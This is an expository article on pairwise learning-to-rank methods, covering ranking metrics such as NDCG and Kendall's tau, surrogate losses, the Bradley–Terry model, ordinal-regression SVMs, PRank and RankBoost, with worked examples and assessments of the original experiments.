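# Pairwise learning to rank: from RankSVM and RankBoost to RankNet and language-model reward models

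## What a ranking function does and how it is judged

Learning to rank is a branch of machine learning that fits functions to put items in order, such as web pages for a query, films for a viewer, or candidate answers to a question. In the pairwise form, the training data are statements that one item should rank above another, and the aim is a function whose ordering agrees with as many of these statements as possible. Researchers at universities and search companies developed most of the basic methods between about 1998 and 2010, largely for web search. One of these methods, a logistic loss on pairs, later became the usual way to train reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones.

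### The scoring function

The first version of Google was a late-1990s prototype at Stanford University with an index of at least 24 million pages. It looked up each query word in its index, collected up to 40,000 pages that contained all the words, scored each page, sorted the pages by score and returned the top of the list. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, by Brin and Page, describes the scoring. For a one-word query, the engine counted the word's occurrences by type, according to whether the word appeared in the title, in the address, in the text of links pointing to the page, or in large or small print. It converted each count into a count-weight that rose at first but soon levelled off, so repeating a word hundreds of times raised a page's score very little. The engine multiplied each count-weight by a fixed weight for its type, added the products, and combined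 the sum with PageRank, a measure of a page's importance based on the links leading to it. For longer queries, it also grouped the distances between the words on the page into ten bins, from an exact phrase to "not even close", and gave each combination of type and distance its own weight.

Researchers call these measurements features. A feature may describe the match between query and page, such as the number of words they share, or the page alone, such as its PageRank. The scoring function turns a page's features into one number. The simplest scoring function is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

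The hard part was choosing the weights, which Brin and Page called "something of a black art". Trusted users of their engine could rate all the results of a search, and the engine stored the ratings. Whenever the designers changed the ranking function, they could check the effect on those earlier searches. In learning to rank, an algorithm adjusts the function instead. The need for automation grew with the number of features. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) used 569 features for a commercial search engine, far more than anyone could balance by hand. The layout of the data has hardly changed since. According to its documentation, XGBoost, a current software library for boosted decision trees, takes a table of features, a relevance label for each document and a grouping of the documents by query.

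### Why only the order within a query counts

The grouping by query matters because nobody compares a page returned for "jaguar" with a page returned for "income tax". Suppose three pages for one query have scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. Adding 100 to all three doesn't change their order, and the scores for another query can be shifted by a different amount, such as −7, without changing the order there. A training method that tries to match particular score values, as in ordinary prediction, therefore solves a harder problem than ranking requires.

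A method that predicts relevance grades by minimizing squared error can favor the worse of two rankings. Suppose assessors give three pages the grades 2, 0 and 1, where a higher grade means a more relevant page. One function scores the pages 12, 10 and 11, which ranks them correctly. Another scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which places the useless page above the moderately useful one. The total squared error is 300 for the correct ranking and 1.85 for the flawed one. Pairwise methods avoid this problem by using only the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other, so any constant added to both scores cancels. Burges and colleagues gave this as their reason for making the loss depend only on the difference.

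Comparing documents only within a query also removes the need for a fixed scale of relevance across all queries. Joachims pointed out in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) that two documents with identical features may deserve quite different ranks for two different queries, because the documents they compete with differ. A fixed scale would rule this out.

### Two ways to judge an ordering

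Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two orderings by counting pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same item first and discordant if they disagree. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs, tau is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. In an example from Joachims, one ranking lists five documents as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another lists them as 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. The rankings disagree on three of the ten pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. When one of the orderings is the correct one, the discordant pairs are the misordered pairs, and raising tau means reducing their number. If documents are labeled only as relevant or irrelevant, reducing misordered pairs moves the relevant ones up the list on average.

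A weakness of tau for web search is that swapping the first two results changes it as much as swapping the last two, although most people never look at the bottom of the list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, observed that a highly relevant document is worth more to the reader than a marginal one, and that any document is worth less further down the list because the reader is less likely to reach it. Their measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), divides each document's gain by a logarithm of its rank, adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the best possible ordering. They chose the logarithm because dividing by the rank itself would have given almost no weight to documents past the first few results, which some readers do reach.

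In the form that became common in learning to rank, the gain is 2^grade − 1 and the divisor at rank j is log(1 + j). Grade 1 then has a gain of 1, grade 2 a gain of 3 and grade 4 a gain of 15. Take the three pages again, shown in the order 2, 0, 1. With logarithms to base 2, the divisors at the three ranks are 1, 1.58 and 2, so the total is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 3.5. The ideal order 2, 1, 0 gives 3/1 + 1/1.58 + 0 = 3.63. NDCG is 3.5/3.63 = 0.96. (The base of the logarithm cancels in the division.) The same arithmetic for all six orders of these pages gives:

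| Grades from top to bottom | Misordered pairs | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | −1.00 | 0.59 |

The orders 2, 0, 1 and 1, 2, 0 each contain one misordered pair, so they have the same tau. NDCG is much lower for the second order, because its mistake is at the top. NDCG is still 0.59 for the fully reversed list, so a value of 0.6 can be a very poor result. It is therefore more useful for comparing systems on the same queries than as an absolute score.

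NDCG has more than one definition, so comparing scores requires care. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the grade itself as the gain and, with a base-2 logarithm, discounted only from rank 3. Their formula gives a list with grades 2, 0, 1 an NDCG of 0.88, while the later formula gives 0.96. Authors also cut the list at different depths. Burges and colleagues stopped at rank 15, a little beyond what most users see at first.

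### Three substitutes for counting mistakes

Gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a function with many weights, cannot directly find the weights that leave the fewest misordered pairs or give the highest NDCG. It works out how the error changes when each weight moves a little, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. But the number of misordered pairs depends only on the sign of each score difference. If a small change of weights moves a pair's score difference from −0.30 to −0.29, the pair is still misordered. The count changes only when two documents change places, and there it jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. NDCG has the same problem because it too depends on the scores only through the sorted order. Direct search is also difficult. Joachims notes that, even for linear functions,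 finding the weights that satisfy the most preferences is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical time.

Pairwise methods therefore replace the count with a smooth or at least continuous loss that falls as the score difference rises. Three such losses are common. If s is the score difference, the hinge loss is 1 − s when s is below 1 and zero otherwise, the exponential loss is e^(−s), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), with the natural logarithm.

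| Score difference s | Misordered? | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0 | tie | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −2 | yes | 3 | 7.39 | 2.13 |

The Ranking SVM uses the hinge loss, RankBoost uses the exponential loss, and RankNet, the neural network of Burges and colleagues, uses the logistic loss. The hinge loss is zero once a pair is correctly ordered by a margin of 1, so that pair no longer influences training. The other two losses never reach zero, so they keep pushing correctly ordered pairs apart, though ever more weakly. For misordered pairs, the exponential loss grows fastest. It is 148 at a score difference of −5, so a single preference recorded backwards can outweigh a hundred correct ones. The hinge and logistic losses grow only linearly for such pairs, which Burges and colleagues expected to make the logistic loss more robust to noisy labels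 than a quadratic one.

None of the three losses is what a search engine designer cares about. For example, scoring function A might order nine of ten pairs correctly, each with a score difference of 1, and get one badly wrong at −3. Scoring function B might order seven correctly with a difference of 1 and get three slightly wrong at −0.5. The total hinge loss is lower for A (4 against 4.5), but the exponential loss is much lower for B (7.5 against 23.4), and the logistic loss is somewhat lower for B (5.1 against 5.9). Training with either of those last two losses would favor B, though it gets more pairs wrong.

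*Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2009) gives a weaker guarantee by showing that the losses of Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet are upper bounds on the ranking error, as measured by NDCG and similar measures. The table shows this for a single pair, where the hinge and exponential losses are at least 1 whenever the pair is in the wrong order, and so is the logistic loss after division by log 2, or 0.69. Driving the loss close to zero in training therefore also drives the error close to zero. Real preferences are noisy and sometimes contradictory, so no function gets the loss close to zero on them, and the bound then still allows cases like A and B.

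### The Bradley–Terry model

The logistic loss has a second justification, from statistics. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for experiments in which people compare items two at a time. Each item i has a positive strength π_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is π_i/(π_i + π_j). Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry found it independently. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest arose from tests of taste and smell, where no measuring instrument exists and judges tire if given many samples at once.

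Bradley's worked example is a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all, none of them between versions 3 and 4. The fitted strengths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The model gives version 2 an 83% chance against version 1, where tasters had preferred it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. It also gives version 3 a 62% chance against version 4, a pair no taster compared. Bradley checked the fit against a looser model with a separate probability for every pair and found no reason to doubt the simpler one. In his experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits, and where it fails, some item often has a characteristic that the others lack.

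The link to scoring functions takes one line. Write each strength as e raised to a score, π_i = e^(s_i). Then

π_i/(π_i + π_j) = e^(s_i)/(e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

which is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of 2 means a probability of 0.88, a difference of 0 means 0.5, and a difference of −2 means 0.12. Multiplying every strength by the same number changes no probability, and in terms of scores this is the added constant that leaves a ranking alone. To fit the model one looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, or, what comes to the same, that make the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities smallest. The negative logarithm of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is log(1 + e^(−s)), the logistic loss. Minimizing that loss over a set of pairs is thus the same computation as fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which a function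 of the features supplies the strengths.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived in many ways, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect a long list of them in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest, due to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, starts from transitivity, which means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Good expressed this in terms of odds by requiring the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, each pair has odds of 1.5, so the odds of A over C are 2.25 and the probability is 0.69. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If we pick any item as a reference and let every other item's score be its log odds against that reference, the log odds between any two items must be the difference of their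 scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Good's assumption is convenient, but there are alternatives, such as the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to data.

Any scoring function ranks items transitively, whatever loss it is trained with, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Recorded preferences, however, can contain cycles. If three judgments put A over B, B over C and C over A, every ordering of the three items gets at least one judgment wrong. The logistic loss on these judgments is smallest when all three scores are equal, which ranks no item above another.

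Pooling different people's judgments can also make items look nearly tied, even without a cycle. Bradley and Terry had two judges taste roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, close to a draw. Bradley attributes the clear differences in the separate results to disagreement between the judges.

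## Ranking as ordinal regression with large margins, 1998–2000

Cohen, Schapire and Singer, in *Learning to Order Things* (1999; earlier version 1998), learned a function that compares two items directly, without a scoring function, and then looked for the order that agrees best with its comparisons. One of their examples is an email reader who sees a list of messages and opens the third one first. This suggests that the message should have been higher in the list, but it doesn't show that the message is urgent or give a number for its urgency.

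Their preference function, PREF(u, v), runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 recommends ranking u above v, a value near 0 recommends the reverse, and 1/2 is an abstention. The function is a weighted average of "ranking experts", such as several search engines that each return their own list for a query. After each query the user supplies some preferences, and the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by β^L, where L is the share of those preferences that the expert got wrong and β is a constant between 0 and 1. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, an expert that got everything wrong loses half its weight relative to one that got everything right. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for β = 0.5 and N experts, the total loss of the average is at most 1.39 times the best single expert's loss plus 2 ln N.

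### Finding the order that agrees best

Cohen and colleagues measured the agreement between an order and PREF by summing PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order puts u above v. They proved that finding the order with the highest total is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like finding the best linear weights. The proof uses the known NP-complete problem of deciding, for a list of triples (a, b, c), whether a single order can arrange every triple as a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b. For each triple, they introduced three experts, whose only preferences are a over b, b over c and c over a, respectively. No order can satisfy all three, and an order satisfies two of them exactly when it arranges the triple in one of the permitted ways. An algorithm that always found the best order would therefore also solve the older problem.

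Finding the best order is difficult when experts can place items at three or more levels, or at two levels with the option to abstain. If every expert only sorts items into "good" and "bad", the best order is easy to find by sorting items by the total weight of the experts that call them good.

For the general case they used a greedy algorithm based on each item's potential, which is the total preference for the item over the others minus the total preference for the others over it. The algorithm puts the item with the highest potential at the top of the list, removes it from consideration, updates the remaining potentials, and repeats for the next position. In their example, an expert with weight 1/4 ranks b above a above c and has no opinion on d. An expert with weight 3/4 ties b and d for first, followed by c and then a.

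| Item | Potential at the start | After removing b | After removing d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| b | 2 | | |
| c | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| d | 1.5 | 1.5 | |

The resulting order is b, d, c, a. The algorithm reaches at least half of the best possible agreement because the potentials add up to zero. The highest potential is therefore never negative, so the total preference for the chosen item over the remaining items is at least as large as the total preference against it. This guarantee is weak, since the better of a random order and its reverse also reaches half. The greedy method did better in practice. On random preferences among three to nine items, where Cohen and colleagues could find the best order by trying every one, an improved version came within about 5% of the best agreement.

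### Ranks as intervals on a line

In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer learned a score, which they called a utility, and so avoided searching for an order. Their task was ordinal regression, the prediction of labels that have an order but no distances between them, such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant". Ordinary classification ignores the order, while ordinary regression needs a number for each label and therefore an assumption about how far apart the labels are.

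In their model, a linear utility U(x) = w·x, with weights w and features x, places each item on a line, and thresholds divide the line into one interval per rank. An item has rank r_i if U(x) lies between θ(r_{i−1}) and θ(r_i), with the outermost thresholds at minus and plus infinity. If the finite thresholds are 0 and 1.5, for example, a document with a utility of 0.7 falls in the middle interval and is partially relevant.

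Herbrich and colleagues counted an error whenever a function failed to give the higher-ranked of two items a strictly higher rank, so a predicted tie between items with different true ranks is also an error. They built a new training set in which each example is a pair of items with different ranks, labeled +1 or −1 depending on which item ranks higher. Five documents with the grades 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 form ten pairs, two of them ties, and so give eight examples. They proved that a function's error on the original data equals its classification error on the new set, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the function. Ordinal regression can therefore be solved by minimizing classification error on pairs.

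With a linear utility, w·x⁽¹⁾ > w·x⁽²⁾ is equivalent to w·(x⁽¹⁾ − x⁽²⁾) > 0, so the classifier is linear and its input is the difference between the two feature vectors. If a page with features (3, 1) should rank above one with features (1, 2), the training example is (2, −1) with the label +1. The weights w = (1, 1) give this example a score of 1, which is positive, so they rank the two pages correctly.

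Herbrich and colleagues fitted w with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For each pair i with label z_i, they required

z_i w·(x_i⁽¹⁾ − x_i⁽²⁾) ≥ 1 − ξ_i, with ξ_i ≥ 0,

and among all solutions they chose the one that minimizes

‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i.

The variable ξ_i measures how far pair i falls short of a score difference of 1, so at the solution it equals the pair's hinge loss. The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. Doubling w doubles every score difference without changing the order, so the ‖w‖² term is needed to discourage meeting the required difference of 1 just by scaling up w. Keeping w short makes the differences large relative to its length. Herbrich and colleagues also bounded the error on new data for functions that order every training pair correctly. The bound shrinks as the smallest gap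 between differently ranked training items grows.

The solution for w is a weighted sum of difference vectors, and pairs that exceed the margin have zero weight. The computation uses the items only through their inner products, so replacing these with a kernel, a function that returns inner products of transformed features, can make the utility nonlinear.

Herbrich and colleagues set the thresholds last. For each two neighboring ranks, they took the pairs from those ranks that meet the constraint with ξ_i = 0, found the pair with the closest utilities, and put the threshold halfway between those utilities. If the utilities are 0.8 and 2.0, the threshold is 1.4. A program that only sorts items doesn't need this step. *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (1999), a book chapter by the same authors, also presents the method and is the version later papers usually cite.

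### What the experiments showed

Herbrich and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data. They scattered 1,000 points over a square, computed a utility for each from a noisy quadratic formula, and divided the utilities into five ranks. They trained every method on samples of 5 to 45 points, with 100 samples of each size, using a kernel that can represent quadratic functions. Their method needed far fewer examples than a multi-class support vector machine, which treats the ranks as unrelated categories. Support vector regression, which treats the ranks as the numbers 1 to 5, did almost as well.

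The other test used OHSUMED, a collection of 348,566 medical documents with graded results for 106 queries. Herbrich and colleagues used a single query with 107 graded documents, about whether progesterone given with estrogen replacement has adverse effects on lipids. They trained on 6 to 24 of these documents and ranked the rest. Their method again did better than the multi-class machine.

This result is weak evidence because it comes from one query out of 106, which could be unusual. The training and test documents both belong to that query, so the test doesn't show whether a function learned on some queries can rank documents for another. Herbrich and colleagues also left out regression, which had nearly matched their method on the artificial data. Their abstract claims an advantage over both classification and regression, but the two experiments support it only for classification.

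### Why the best pair classifier may be intransitive

Herbrich and colleagues remark that the best possible classifier of pairs can be intransitive, even though ranks are ordered and can't form a cycle. This can happen when items with the same features don't always have the same rank. Suppose ranks run from 1 to 9, with 9 the highest. Type A items have rank 2, 4 or 9 with equal chance, type B items 1, 6 or 8, and type C items 3, 5 or 7. Then an A outranks a B, a B outranks a C, and a C outranks an A, each with probability 5/9, so the best guesses for the three pairs form a cycle.

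A utility can't reproduce this cycle. If it orders the types A, B, C, it is wrong in 5 of 9 cases on pairs of A and C, where the free classifier is wrong in 4 of 9. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, the error rises from 44% to 48%. Any ranking has to accept this loss, including one found by the method of Cohen and colleagues, who keep the cycle in PREF but must break it when they choose an order. The single utility breaks it during training, and ranking new items then takes only a sort. The price is that a linear utility can express only some of the possible orders, and the best one may not be among them. (Whether people's actual preferences are intransitive is a separate question, which matters more for reward models.)

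### Dropping the pairs

A thousand ranked examples can form up to 499,500 pairs, and Herbrich and colleagues' optimization has a variable for each of them. Crammer and Singer, in *Pranking with Ranking*, kept the line and its thresholds but trained on the ranks directly. Their algorithm, PRank, handles one example at a time. It predicts a rank and is then given the true one. If the prediction was wrong, PRank moves each threshold on the wrong side of w·x one unit toward the correct side, and moves w·x the other way. For example, an item of rank 4 out of 5 should be above the first three thresholds. If it falls below all of them, PRank lowers those three by 1 and adds 3x to w. In Crammer and Singer's illustration, the item then lands in rank 3, still one rank too low.

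They proved that these updates always keep the thresholds in order. They also bounded the total error, measured in ranks. If some rule of this form, scaled to length 1, ranks every example correctly with margin γ, the total error is at most (k − 1)(R² + 1)/γ², where k is the number of ranks and R is the length of the longest feature vector. This bound doesn't depend on the number of examples.

Crammer and Singer tested PRank on EachMovie, a collection of film ratings, by predicting one viewer's ratings from other viewers' ratings. Across 500 randomly chosen viewers, PRank beat an online regression method and a multi-class method with many more parameters. They report that it beat all the algorithms in Herbrich and colleagues' experiments, but give no figures.

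Shashua and Levin's *Ranking with Large Margin Principle* returned to large margins but did not train on pairs. In their "fixed margin" design, each item has to clear only the thresholds on either side of its own rank, by a distance of 1, so a thousand examples need fewer than 2,000 variables. A second design lets the margin differ from one threshold to the next and maximizes the sum of the margins. On EachMovie, the fixed-margin method was off by about 0.7 of a rating step on average, against about 1.25 for PRank. Shashua and Levin also tried the pairwise method but found it computationally intractable on these data.

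They also sorted photographs of vehicles into small, medium and large. Their error was 0.216 classes on average, and they report 1.408 for PRank. The PRank figure is suspicious, because a program that always answers "medium" is never off by more than 1. It probably reflects how PRank was set up more than what the method can do.

Chu and Keerthi (2005), in *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression*, found that the fixed-margin design can put the thresholds in the wrong order because it doesn't constrain their order. On a small set of student grades, the lower threshold came out at 0.01 and the upper one at −0.15, so no student could receive the middle grade. Adding the constraint made both thresholds −0.07, which still left no room for the middle grade. Their other remedy lets every training item count toward every threshold, and they proved that the thresholds are then in order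 without a constraint. On the same grades, it gave thresholds of −0.51 and 0.74.

The number of variables in both versions grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the measured running time grew slightly faster than the square of the number of examples. On eight benchmark datasets, the version without the constraint had a mean absolute error 3% to 8% lower than ordinary support vector regression. Chu and Keerthi call this improvement large, which seems generous. *Ordinal regression methods* (2016), a survey that includes its own experiments, also found that using the order of the labels improves accuracy. Neither Chu and Keerthi nor Shashua and Levin report a result for the pair method, so their experiments can't show whether dropping the pairs reduces accuracy.

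The number of pairs is a smaller problem in web search, where only documents for the same query need comparing. A hundred queries with 20 documents each give 2,000 documents and almost 2 million pairs, but only 19,000 of the pairs are within a query. The threshold methods also need a rank for every training item on one fixed scale. The email reader who opens the third message first gives only a preference, which a method that trains on pairs can use directly. The Ranking SVM of 2002 kept the difference vectors and the hinge loss, and trained on preferences inferred from search clicks.

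## RankBoost: combining many weak orderings, 1998–2003

Boosting builds an accurate rule by adding up many crude ones, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. Its best-known form, AdaBoost, classifies items. In *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) adapted it to preferences between pairs of items and called the result RankBoost. They wanted to merge the result lists of several search strategies and to recommend films to one viewer from the ratings of others. Two of them, Schapire and Singer, had already worked with Cohen on a method for combining preferences, which involved an NP-hard search. RankBoost avoids that search by learning a score for each item.

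### Features that abstain and feedback on pairs

The inputs to RankBoost are existing orderings, which Freund and colleagues call ranking features. A feature gives each item a number, but only the order of the numbers matters, and it can leave some items unranked. In the film task, each earlier viewer's ratings are one feature, which leaves unranked any film that viewer didn't rate. The final scoring function H must score every film, since it has to rank films that the new viewer hasn't seen.

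RankBoost learns from a feedback function Φ(x₀, x₁), which is positive if x₁ should rank above x₀, negative if it should rank below, and zero if there is no preference. Its absolute value gives the importance of the pair. The feedback need not cover every pair, so someone can compare apples with apples and oranges with oranges without comparing an apple with an orange. The preferences need not be transitive, and the method works even if the data contain both a preference and its opposite.

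RankBoost keeps the positive values of Φ and scales them to add up to 1, which gives each preferred pair a weight D(x₀, x₁). The ranking loss of H is the total weight of the pairs for which H(x₁) ≤ H(x₀). If three preferences have Φ values of 2, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and misordering only the first gives a loss of 0.5. This definition counts a tie as a full error, but Freund and colleagues counted it as half an error in their experiments because breaking ties at random gets half of them right.

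### The algorithm and its bound

RankBoost starts with the weights D₁ = D and repeats the same steps for T rounds. In round t:

1. A separate procedure, the weak learner, receives the current weights D_t and returns a weak ranking h_t, a simple scoring function that should order the heavily weighted pairs correctly.
2. RankBoost chooses a number α_t, the weight of h_t in the final sum.
3. It updates the weight of every pair by

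D_{t+1}(x₀, x₁) = D_t(x₀, x₁) · e^(−α_t(h_t(x₁) − h_t(x₀))) / Z_t,

where the normalizer Z_t makes the new weights add up to 1.

If α_t is positive, this update lowers the weight of pairs that h_t orders correctly and raises the weight of pairs it misorders, so later rounds concentrate on the difficult pairs. The final scoring function is H(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

The product of the normalizers is an upper bound on the ranking loss. To prove this, follow one pair through all T rounds. Its starting weight is multiplied by T exponentials and divided by T normalizers. The exponents add up to −s, where s = H(x₁) − H(x₀) is the final score difference, so

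D_{T+1}(x₀, x₁) = D(x₀, x₁) · e^(−s) / (Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

The weights on the left add up to 1 over all pairs, so the sum of D(x₀, x₁) · e^(−s) over all pairs equals the product of the normalizers, Z₁Z₂…Z_T. The ranking loss is the total weight of the misordered and tied pairs. It is at most this sum, because e^(−s) is at least 1 for those pairs and positive for all others.

The sum is also the weighted exponential loss of H, which each round lowers by making Z_t as small as possible.

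If a weak ranking takes only the values 0 and 1, the best α has a simple formula. Suppose h orders 0.5 of the weight correctly, misorders 0.2 and ties the remaining 0.3. Then

Z = 0.5e^(−α) + 0.2e^α + 0.3.

The slope is zero when e^(2α) = 0.5/0.2, so α = ½ ln 2.5 = 0.46, and Z = 0.3 + 2√(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.93. After the update, the correctly ordered and misordered pairs each have 0.34 of the weight, and the ties have 0.32. The same weak ranking now does no better than chance, so the next round needs a different one.

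If every round had a normalizer of 0.93, the bound would fall to about 0.5 after ten rounds and below 0.001 after a hundred. With 1,000 equally weighted pairs, a loss below 0.001 means every pair is in the right order. The normalizer is not always below 1, however. If the feedback is a cycle of three equally weighted preferences, A over B, B over C and C over A, any weak ranking that splits the items into a higher and a lower group gets one pair right, one wrong and one tied. The best α is then 0 and the normalizer Z is 1, so RankBoost can run on cyclic feedback but learns nothing from this example.

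A weak ranking that misorders more weight than it orders correctly gets a negative α, which means that RankBoost uses it in reverse.

### Weak rankings from thresholds

The weak learner that Freund and colleagues used takes one feature and splits its ordering at a threshold. Items above the threshold get a 1, items at or below it get a 0, and items the feature does not rank all get the same default value, either 0 or 1. For films, such a weak ranking might separate those that a certain viewer rated above three stars from the rest.

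The cut ignores the size of the scores. Iyer (1999), in a master's thesis of the same title, explains why this is safer. Some people give nearly every film one star or five, some give nothing below four, and others give almost everything three. A four-star rating therefore means little without that person's other ratings. Search engines pose a similar problem because some don't publish their scores and the others may use different scales.

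To find the best cut quickly, the weak learner gives each item the same kind of potential that Cohen and colleagues used, the total weight of the pairs in which the item should be above minus the total weight of those in which it should be below. For a given cut, let r be the weight of the correctly ordered pairs minus the weight of the misordered pairs. Then r equals the sum of the potentials of the items that receive a 1. Suppose the items are four films, and the training pairs are A over B with weight 0.4, and C over B, A over D and C over A with weight 0.2 each. One earlier viewer rated three of these films.

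| Film | Viewer's rating | Potential | Sum of potentials down to this film |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | not rated | −0.6 | |

The best cut is below C, with a default of 0 for film B, which gives r = 0.8. A default of 1 would add B's −0.6 to each sum. The weak learner can check every threshold in one pass down a viewer's sorted list. It does this for each viewer and keeps the cut whose r is furthest from zero. RankBoost then sets α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which minimizes an upper bound on Z rather than Z itself. In the earlier example, where r was 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, this formula gives an α of 0.31 and a normalizer of 0.94, compared with 0.46 and 0.93 when Z is minimized exactly. Exact minimization took almost ten times as long on one of the test datasets.

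### Two groups of items

Much feedback divides items into only two groups, such as relevant and irrelevant documents, and prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. Freund and colleagues call this bipartite feedback. With 100 relevant and 10,000 irrelevant documents, there are a million pairs, but RankBoost doesn't need to store them. The factor e^(−α(h(x₁) − h(x₀))) is the product of e^(−αh(x₁)) and e^(αh(x₀)), each of which depends on only one item. If the weight of every pair is the product of two item weights at the start, it stays so after each update. The algorithm therefore keeps 10,100 item weights, and its running time and memory use grow with the number of items, not pairs. The method also works for a sum of such problems, one for each query.

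For bipartite feedback, Freund and colleagues also bounded the difference between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. They assumed that the good and bad items were sampled independently, because pairs that share items aren't independent examples. The bound shrinks as the samples grow and increases with the number of rounds. In practice it is very loose. With 50 rounds, 10,000 items of each kind and the simplest weak rankings the theorem covers, the bound is more than 3, although the loss can't exceed 1.

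### Merging search results

The first experiment used data from Cohen and colleagues on two tasks, finding the homepages of machine-learning researchers and of universities. It had 16 search templates for researchers and 22 for universities. Each template turned a name into a query for the search engine AltaVista, for example by adding the words "machine" and "learning", and kept the top 30 results. Each template was a ranking feature, and the training feedback ranked the correct homepage above every other page returned for the same name. The data included only names for which at least one template had found the homepage, which left 210 researchers and 290 universities. In each of four rotations, RankBoost trained on three quarters of the names and ranked results for the rest.

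The table shows how many names had the correct page ranked first, how many had it in the top 10 and how many had it in the top 30, along with the correct page's average rank. Pages missing from a template's list counted as rank 31.

| Task and method | First | Top 10 | Top 30 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: RankBoost | 102 | 184 | 202 | 4.38 |
| Researchers: best template for first place | 117 | 167 | 181 | 6.80 |
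| Researchers: best template for the top 10 | 112 | 179 | 187 | 5.33 |
| Universities: RankBoost | 95 | 215 | 263 | 7.74 |
| Universities: best template | 112 | 221 | 247 | 8.17 |

Freund and colleagues conclude that RankBoost did as well as the best search template on every measure, but the best template put the right page first for 56% of researchers, against 49% for RankBoost. The comparison put RankBoost at a disadvantage because they picked the best templates by their results on the test data. However, RankBoost's merged list always contained the correct page, while a single template could miss it, which probably explains part of RankBoost's lead in the top 30.

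The weakness at the top of the list is consistent with the ranking loss, which, like Kendall's tau, weights mistakes at the top and bottom equally. Rudin later extended RankBoost with the p-Norm Push, which gives more weight to the top.

This experiment also showed a danger of combining thresholds freely. If some α's are negative, a template can contribute more to pages in the middle of its list than to those at the top. Freund and colleagues tried forcing the total weight of each weak ranking to stay positive. This version fitted the training data less well but made fewer test errors and resisted overfitting, so they used it in both experiments.

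### Recommending films

The second experiment used the EachMovie dataset, which has 2.8 million ratings of 1,628 films by 61,625 viewers. For each target viewer, RankBoost trained on half of the films that person had rated and ranked the other half. The features were the ratings of 100 to 2,000 other viewers, and the results were averaged over 2,000 target viewers and five random splits of the data.

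Freund and colleagues compared RankBoost with three other methods. Linear regression predicted the target viewer's ratings from those of the other viewers. A nearest-neighbor method copied the ordering of the single most similar viewer. Vector similarity averaged how far the other viewers had rated a film above or below their own means, giving more weight to viewers whose ratings were more similar to the target's.

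RankBoost clearly beat regression and nearest neighbor on all four measures, which were the share of misordered pairs and three measures of how high the viewer's favorite films ranked. Regression misordered almost as many pairs as random guessing. Freund and colleagues took this as support for using relative preferences instead of rating values, but they also noted that regression might have overfitted and that boosting itself might explain the difference. Vector similarity gives further reason for caution, since it came close to RankBoost while using rating values, adjusted for each viewer's average.

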